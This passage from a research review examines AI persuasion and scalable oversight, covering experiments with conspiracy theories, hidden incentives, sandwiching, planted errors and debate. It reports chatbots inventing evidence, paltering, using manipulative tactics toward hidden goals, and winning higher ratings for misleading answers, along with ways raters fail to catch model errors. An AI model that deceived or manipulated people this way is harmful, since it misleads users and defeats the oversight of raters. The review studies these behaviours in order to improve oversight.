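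In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans across four experiments and had each person name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated the theory's likelihood between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part, so belief could rise about as far as it could fall. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

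In the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards and allowed it to make up evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference that could easily be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and was nearly as effective. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

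The true arguments more often caused large changes in belief, an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The false arguments made many people a little more open to a theory, while the true ones convinced a smaller number to give it up. Measuring the share of raters who cross a threshold, such as 80% confidence, could therefore give quite different results from measuring the average change.

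#### Misleading chatbots got better ratings

Participants in the first two experiments rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. They also said the promoting chatbot gave them more new information and was more collaborative. In the first experiment, argument strength averaged 4.11 out of 5 for the chatbot promoting the theory and 3.84 for the one arguing against it. Participants considered both about equally unbiased. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the chatbot for misleading people.

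This may be partly because people had chosen theories they found somewhat believable, so a chatbot that supported the theory was agreeing with them. The pattern may also not hold in general. In a pooled analysis in the same paper, the chatbots that argued *against* the theories received better ratings, although the abstract and discussion repeat the first result.

#### When truth has an advantage

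Persuasion toward truth and toward error had nearly equal effects on uncertain people, but confident people were harder to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used 677 cases in which a person disagreed with an AI persuader to estimate how much more effective the AI was when it was right. For people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the advantage was 1 point on one measure of persuasion and 5 on the other. For people who were 90% confident, it was 17 and 14 points. Among confident people, those who were right were harder to persuade than those who were wrong.

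This makes sense if confident people who are right usually have reasons for their answer and can use them to test the AI's argument. It may also explain why studies disagree about whether truth has an advantage. Experiments on people who know little about a question will tend to find none, and raters judging work beyond their own knowledge are in the same position. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that a lone consultant changed right and wrong judgments at nearly the same rate.

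### Do false claims do the persuading?

If an AI needs false claims to persuade people of false conclusions, checking its claims would help separate good influence from bad. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and the answer seems to depend on the topic.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with AI models. Most of these issues have no correct answer, so the researchers checked the accuracy of the models' claims rather than whether people's changes of opinion were mistakes. A model with web search rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

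Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise found that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders.

But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate:

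| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained to predict persuasion | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

The reward model is the closest parallel to RLHF. At each turn, it picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates, and this selection for persuasiveness alone slightly reduced accuracy. For the most persuasive combinations of model and method, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

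These false claims may have been a by-product of producing many facts, since a model that has to produce many may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

#### An instruction to tell the truth

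Costello and colleagues got a different result with conspiracy theories. In their third experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was promoting a theory or arguing against it. The share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% when GPT-4o promoted a theory, and stayed at around 4% when it argued against one.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Share of arguments against the theory needed to break even |
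|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 48% |
| Must be truthful | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 29% |

The instruction removed most of the chatbot's ability to persuade people of conspiracy theories but little, if any, of its ability to persuade people against them. The researchers tested the two instructions in separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other, so differences between the samples might explain some of the change. They probably don't explain all of it, because the drop in the chatbot's ability to promote conspiracy theories was so large.

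In about 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for some of the effect. When the chatbot did promote the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as it was without the instruction.

The results of the two sets of experiments may be consistent. Most political positions have real evidence in their favour, so a model can be persuasive without making anything up. A false conspiracy theory has much less, so a model that must stick to the facts has fewer arguments to use. If this explanation is right, checking claims should be more useful when one side is plainly false than when both sides have a reasonable case.

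Some models also resist instructions to mislead. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four leading models of early 2026 to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince. Keeping only the conversations in which the model complied would give a cleaner measure of the effect of its arguments, but would lose some of the benefit of random assignment, because models may comply more often when a theory is easier to defend.

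#### Misleading people with true statements

Accurate claims can still mislead. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, chatbots promoting conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The chatbots emphasised suggestive facts, left out context or placed true statements side by side to imply something false, a practice called *paltering*. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and that it sprays some regions from aircraft, and leave the listener to connect the two.

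A fact-checker who assesses one claim at a time would find nothing wrong with an argument that misleads only by leaving out context. To catch it, someone has to ask what the listener will conclude from all the claims together, and whether the missing context would change that conclusion. This check is much harder to automate and requires someone who knows the missing facts.

### Misleading means and false conclusions

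Random assignment separates true conclusions from false ones, but the way an AI reaches them is a separate matter. All four combinations occur:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fair means | A chatbot cites real evidence against a conspiracy theory | An AI gives its honest best answer, which happens to be wrong |
| Misleading means | A chatbot makes up evidence against a conspiracy theory | A chatbot picks out true facts to make a false theory look likely |

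Persuasion toward a true conclusion sometimes relies on made-up evidence. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 11.8% of the chatbot's claims against conspiracy theories were clearly false. People who gave up a false theory because of those claims became more accurate, but they now believe false claims about the evidence and might return to the theory if they learned those claims were false.

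Conversely, a model can mislead raters through honest error, as with GPT-4's wrong answers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Counting every such case as manipulation would make the least knowledgeable model look the most manipulative.

#### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the means of persuasion directly. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to support a policy, choose a particular investment fund or prefer one food supplement. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics. In another they told it only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A third group read cards that presented a similarly one-sided case instead of talking to an AI.

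The cards are a useful comparison because any one-sided information may change minds. If the AI changes more minds than the cards do, something about the conversation must be responsible. That could be manipulation, but people may also learn more when they can ask questions. The researchers suggest that being able to ask about technical details is one reason the AI did so well on investments.

An AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, attacks on other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, with no significant difference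 between the two.

Asking for manipulation did strengthen more people's existing preferences between the funds and change more people's minds about the supplements. On supplements, the version that hadn't been told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it attacked other groups or tried to make people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt because someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

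This evaluation has no answer key, because the policies were partly matters of values and the researchers invented the funds and supplements so that each had advantages and drawbacks. They call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes caused by good reasons. The list of eight tactics doesn't include invented studies or selective quotation, which were among the most effective methods of the models trained by Wen and colleagues, so a model could avoid all eight and still fill its answers with fabricated evidence.

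#### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) classified influence by whom it benefits. For their study, PUPPET, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as money, health and relationships. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as steering the user toward spending or toward depending on the chatbot. Others had a prosocial one, such as pointing out cheaper options or encouraging the user to seek support offline. A third set had no hidden incentive. Before and after the conversation, people rated how much they agreed with a statement related to the incentive.

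The harmful versions moved people about 10 points in the intended direction on a 100-point scale. The prosocial versions moved them by −2.8 or −0.4 points, depending on whether the model had personal information about the user, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Personal information made no significant difference for the harmful versions either.

AI may appear better at harmful persuasion than at beneficial persuasion because of where people's opinions start. Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the prosocial statements, leaving them little room to agree more. Someone who rates a prosocial statement at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points, while someone who rates a harmful one at 20 can move up by 80. Costello and colleagues recruited people who started near the middle, and the gap between the two directions mostly disappeared. Repeating PUPPET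 with people who are unsure about both kinds of statement would show how much of the difference comes from their starting points.

PUPPET also measured changes in belief. Many of its statements concern values or personal choices, such as how much to rely on a chatbot, and the researchers decided which direction of change was harmful. That is reasonable for a study of conflicts of interest, but the result doesn't show whether people's beliefs became more or less accurate.

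### Measuring both the means and the accuracy

Measures of tactics don't require an answer key, so developers can use them on politics, personal advice and other matters without agreed answers. Effects on people also vary a lot by setting. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between subject areas and between countries, with participants in India often responding differently from those in the UK and the US.

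Measuring tactics is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, though. Shen and colleagues applied several existing manipulation-detection methods to their conversations, and none correlated well with how far people's beliefs had moved. Models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, but such a prediction would still not show whether the change made beliefs more accurate. A developer who wants raters to reach correct verdicts has to measure g and h.

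Measuring accuracy can't replace measuring tactics either, even for developers who don't consider manipulation wrong in itself. A model that is rewarded for making up evidence when it is right may also do so when it is wrong, since the reward doesn't depend on whether it is right. Checking against an answer key would show only successes until the model started making mistakes. Misleading arguments for true conclusions could therefore be an early warning of harm, although none of these studies tested whether they predict it.

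The two kinds of measure would work best in the same experiment. Researchers could randomly assign which side an AI argues for and whether it may mislead, then calculate g and h with and without permission to mislead. If permission raised h but not g, as the comparison between the conspiracy experiments suggests, a ban on misleading would protect people with almost no loss of accurate beliefs. If it raised both g and h, developers would have to decide whether avoiding manipulation was worth losing some accurate beliefs.

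#### Checking whether a belief survives correction

Correcting the AI's false claims afterwards and seeing what happens to the belief may also show whether someone was informed or misled. After the chatbots had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information. A second chatbot then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, more than the original rise. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against a theory also got a correction, but they kept their new belief.

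This may not cleanly separate the two kinds of persuasion, because the correction probably did more than remove false claims. Removing them alone should have returned belief to about where it started, but it ended up 5.8 points lower. This suggests that the second chatbot also argued against the theory or that people overreacted to learning they had been misled. A fairer version would give everyone the same kind of correction, written by someone who checks each claim and adds missing context without knowing which side is true. Beliefs based on good evidence should then change little, and those based on fabrication or paltering should weaken, whether or not their conclusions were true.

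## Do results from tasks with known answers hold where no answer is known?

Results from tasks with known answers probably carry over to somewhat harder tasks of the same kind, but no experiment has shown that they carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Comparing ratings with ground truth requires an answer key, and a developer with a key can train on it directly and hardly needs raters. Manipulation matters most where there is no key, because people may never discover a convincing mistake. Researchers therefore have to study raters on questions with known answers and then argue that their findings apply where no answer is known.

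### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way to simulate tasks with no known answer by using tasks that experts can judge. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts, so the model is "sandwiched" between them. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as the experts would, without their help, and the experts judge only the final result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable health advice from a model trained on a huge amount of good and bad medical writing, and doctors would then judge the advice.

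Researchers who use this design assume that a non-expert working with today's model is in much the same position as an expert working with a more capable AI. Both use a system that has information they lack, and neither can be sure when to believe it. The difference is that the researchers can check afterwards whether the non-expert was right.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with encouraging results. Five people answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which require specialist knowledge. Another five had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. All the questions had four options, and participants could chat with an AI assistant however they liked.

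| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people working with a model did better than either alone, but the experiment was small and easier than real oversight. They excluded the best participant on each task, whose unaided scores of 84% and 89% were too high for a non-expert. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. Participants' confidence was not always reliable either. When the remaining four people's combined answer to an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

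#### A simpler explanation

Participants said they had cross-examined the model, for instance by asking about each option separately. Recchia and colleagues checked the transcripts to see whether longer conversations went with better answers. On the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly (p = 0.013), and they did best when they sent none. The pattern recurred when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. On the reading task, conversation length made no detectable difference.

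This pattern fits Recchia and colleagues' suspicion that raters often answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest. The transcripts alone can't prove it, because people checking the model carefully would also talk longer about hard questions. But a rough calculation fits their explanation. People who score 57.2% on four-option questions know about 43% of the answers, if they guess the rest. If they kept those answers and accepted the model's direct answer to everything else, they would score about 76%, which is almost exactly what they did score.

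The same calculation for the reading task gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, but participants reported asking the model for quotations and looking for them in the text, so some probably did catch errors. Both estimates are rough, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard.

A rater who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest stops providing oversight as the model improves. If the model's errors fall evenly across the questions, a rater who knows 43% of the answers will catch 43% of the errors. But an improving model will tend to learn common knowledge first. Once it correctly answers every question the rater can, the rater catches none of its remaining errors. The joint score keeps rising because the model's own score does, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice that the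 rater had stopped contributing.

Recchia and colleagues want researchers to compare any oversight method with *open consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model as the adviser. In their main experiment, people who spent 20 minutes checking GPT-4's answers did no better than GPT-4 alone.

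### Substitutes for an answer key

#### Planted errors

When researchers can't establish how good an output is, they can still make it worse on purpose and see whether raters notice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with 12 experts who scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had moved some of its scores by two points or more. The analysis used 26 of these altered scores.

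The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. If we count every score they didn't object to as accepted, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 and their threshold (c) about −0.7, so they could tell correct scores from wrong ones but were lenient. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They rarely revised their own scores, and did so about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. That isn't necessarily a failure, because an expert who distrusts the AI's score has no reason to change their own.

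Raters may miss real errors more often than planted ones. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that viewers could verify from the video itself and on which the experts had a clear view. One video about cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted this at first, and only the AI pointed it out. This error would not have qualified as a planted one, because recognizing it requires outside knowledge.

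Whether people detect an error also depends on how it shows up. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was sometimes faulty. They readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but often missed faults that passed the checks, even while feeling highly confident. The detection rate for one kind of planted error may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can spot a single planted flaw in a research proposal. It treats its own accuracy figures as optimistic because real proposals may have several weaknesses that interact, and come without an intact version for comparison.

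#### Flaws that experts have marked

A rater who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason is still marked correct against a simple answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts recorded whether the reasoning goes wrong and where. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at recognising flawed solutions but worse at identifying the flaw. A rater with the same weakness might do well in an experiment by reacting to superficial signs of error, then fail on harder work that lacks those signs.

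The datasets depend on experts agreeing about what is wrong, but experts sometimes disagree. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misidentified its errors. The best model's explanation of what was wrong matched the experts' record in 40% of cases, and other human experts' explanations matched it in 26%. In medicine, the best model found the recorded error in 80% of flawed answers, while a single clinician found it in 34%. Several clinicians contributed to the record, and together they can still grade such a model, but a model may eventually make mistakes that no panel can find.

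#### Outcomes, proofs and disagreement

Hindsight ratings rely on delayed outcomes, which let people judge advice that no expert could have judged in advance. But people have to wait for those outcomes, and some actions are too dangerous to try. Cotra also expects that highly capable systems could eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes.

A proof checker can verify a formal proof that is too long or too strange for any mathematician to follow. Researchers could therefore show mathematicians an AI's explanations of true and false mathematical claims and measure how many of the false ones they accept, even where no human expert could tell which are true. This would test raters in the situation that sandwiching only imitates. The false claims would need machine-checked disproofs, because failing to find a proof doesn't make a claim false. However, the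 checker verifies the formal proof, not the explanation that raters read, and most questions outside mathematics have no formal version.

Comparing AI models' answers for disagreement is a cheaper way to spot errors and requires no answer key. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on MMLU, a model of the same size from a different family was as useful for spotting errors as a much stronger model, but that a stronger model was more useful on open-ended trivia questions. Like agreement among human raters, this method misses mistakes that the models share.

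### When the judge can see everything

In many of the experiments that favour debate, the judge can't read the text that settles the question, so a critic helps partly by revealing evidence. An expert overseeing a more capable AI may instead have all the evidence but fail to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this second situation with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged it with the whole problem in view. In open consultancy, the proposer also argued for its answer. In debate, a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

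Debate made judges' verdicts more accurate in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges wrongly rejected about as many correct answers as before. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairings. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. They measured checking by reviewing verdicts that turned out to be correct:

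| Pairing | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|
| The three that gained | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss models | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Smaller Qwen models | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the last two pairings, the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it, so adding a critic made the judge do less work. People may react the same way to a second adviser, but this experiment can't show that.

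Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so their separate effects are unclear. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the findings apply to open-ended work, such as judging research proposals. On such work, developers could observe whether a judge checks the critic's claims, but they would still need an answer key to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. The experiment also tested only the quality of verdicts, not what happens when a model trains on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate's main benefit emerged during training.

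### How many ratings a test needs

AI judges can give thousands of verdicts cheaply, but human raters can't, and a change in the false positive rate is expensive to detect. If separate groups of raters judge the old and new versions of a model, the number of incorrect outputs that each group must rate is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 30% to 40%, this is 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 incorrect outputs per group. A rise from 30% to 48%, about the size that Wen and colleagues found in programming, would take only about 110.

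Raters also have to judge the correct outputs mixed in with the incorrect ones, so the total grows as the model improves:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs each group must rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 700 |
| 10% | 3,500 |
| 1% | 35,000 |

At 20 minutes per output, 3,500 ratings would take each group almost 1,200 hours. Researchers can reduce this time by selecting more wrong outputs if they have an answer key, or by planting errors. However, raters who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than they would be in practice.

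The formula treats every rating as independent, but one person's ratings tend to be similar, so researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of incorrect outputs each person rates and ρ is the correlation between that person's verdicts on them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the requirement rises by 45%, to about 510 incorrect outputs and 5,100 ratings per group.

Reusing the same outputs can be an even bigger problem. In Recchia and colleagues' statistical model of their main experiment, the probabilities people gave to the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Their 106 participants produced 1,272 ratings of wrong answers, but these covered only 12 different errors. Such a study can establish how people respond to those 12 errors, but it provides much weaker evidence about how they respond to a model's errors in general. Adding new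 errors would have strengthened that evidence more than adding participants.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

Cotra argues for transfer on the grounds of continuity. If a method helps people at several levels of ability match the experts in many subjects, she sees no particular reason why it should stop working when the model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Nothing about the rater changes at that point. But the method must not rely on the experts' knowledge, or it will fail as soon as there are no experts to draw on.

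Researchers would therefore learn more by giving the same task to beginners, students and specialists than by making a single comparison. They could measure how the false positive rate changes as the gap in skill between rater and model widens. If the rate stayed flat, it would be reasonable to extrapolate to slightly wider gaps. If it rose steadily, they could at least estimate how much higher it would be at those gaps. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that would suit such comparisons: how much better an AI scores under an oversight method when it tells the truth than when it deceives.

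*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that results from tasks with known answers hold where no answer is known. It discusses AI agents that do safety research, which involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is judging from laboratory tests how an AI will behave once people depend on it.

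One reason results from tasks with known answers may not hold elsewhere is that training on approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Errors that researchers plant, or that a model makes before such training, may therefore be easier to find than the errors that matter. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might test whether a model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model can infer that it is being tested. Some correct solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. A non-expert in a sandwiching experiment lacks knowledge that other people have and could in principle explain, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments that nobody can explain to the rater.

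Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has often failed in science too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment this way, because the result that reveals the mistake could be a catastrophe.

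In the sandwiching experiment, participants in the reading task found the assistant more helpful on factual questions than on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was. One of them noted that the assistant seemed to invent more when questions were more open-ended. These were one small group's impressions of a 2022 model, but they suggest that a good result on multiple-choice questions may not extend even to open-ended questions about the same story.

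### Value judgments

Some questions may have no independent answer. If a rater approves an AI's argument that a city should build housing on a park, there may be no fact that makes the approval right or wrong. The share of correct outputs is then undefined, and so is the approval-correctness gap. A reader of Cotra's post raised a similar objection, writing that people largely agree on what makes medical advice good, so success with medical advice wouldn't show how to build an AI that does good things where people dispute the standards.

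Another commenter thought such disputes matter less than they seem to, because the values that decide whether an AI is safe are mostly so obvious that nobody mentions them, such as not flooding a room to fill a cauldron. If that is right, near-universal agreement could serve as the answer key for many of the most important cases. It would still not cover politics, personal advice or much else that people ask chatbots about.

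Quality ratings often fall between fact and preference. When the experts in the EduPanel study scored the videos alone, they agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Alpha rose to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores. A researcher can check whether the experts' ratings of factual accuracy moved towards the truth, but a change in their ratings of how well a video suits a beginner is harder to check, because the AI may have pointed out something they had missed or just given them all the same opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends reporting contested items separately and keeping them for human review, so that a high average on easy items doesn't hide them.

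Many value judgments also rest on facts that researchers can check. Whether the housing plan is fair may depend on who could afford the homes and how many people use the park. Researchers could correct any false claims the AI made about these facts, as Costello and colleagues did for conspiracy theories. If many raters then changed their minds, the AI would have won their approval partly by misinforming them, whatever the right decision about the park is. But researchers cannot use an answer key to determine how much weight the park deserves.
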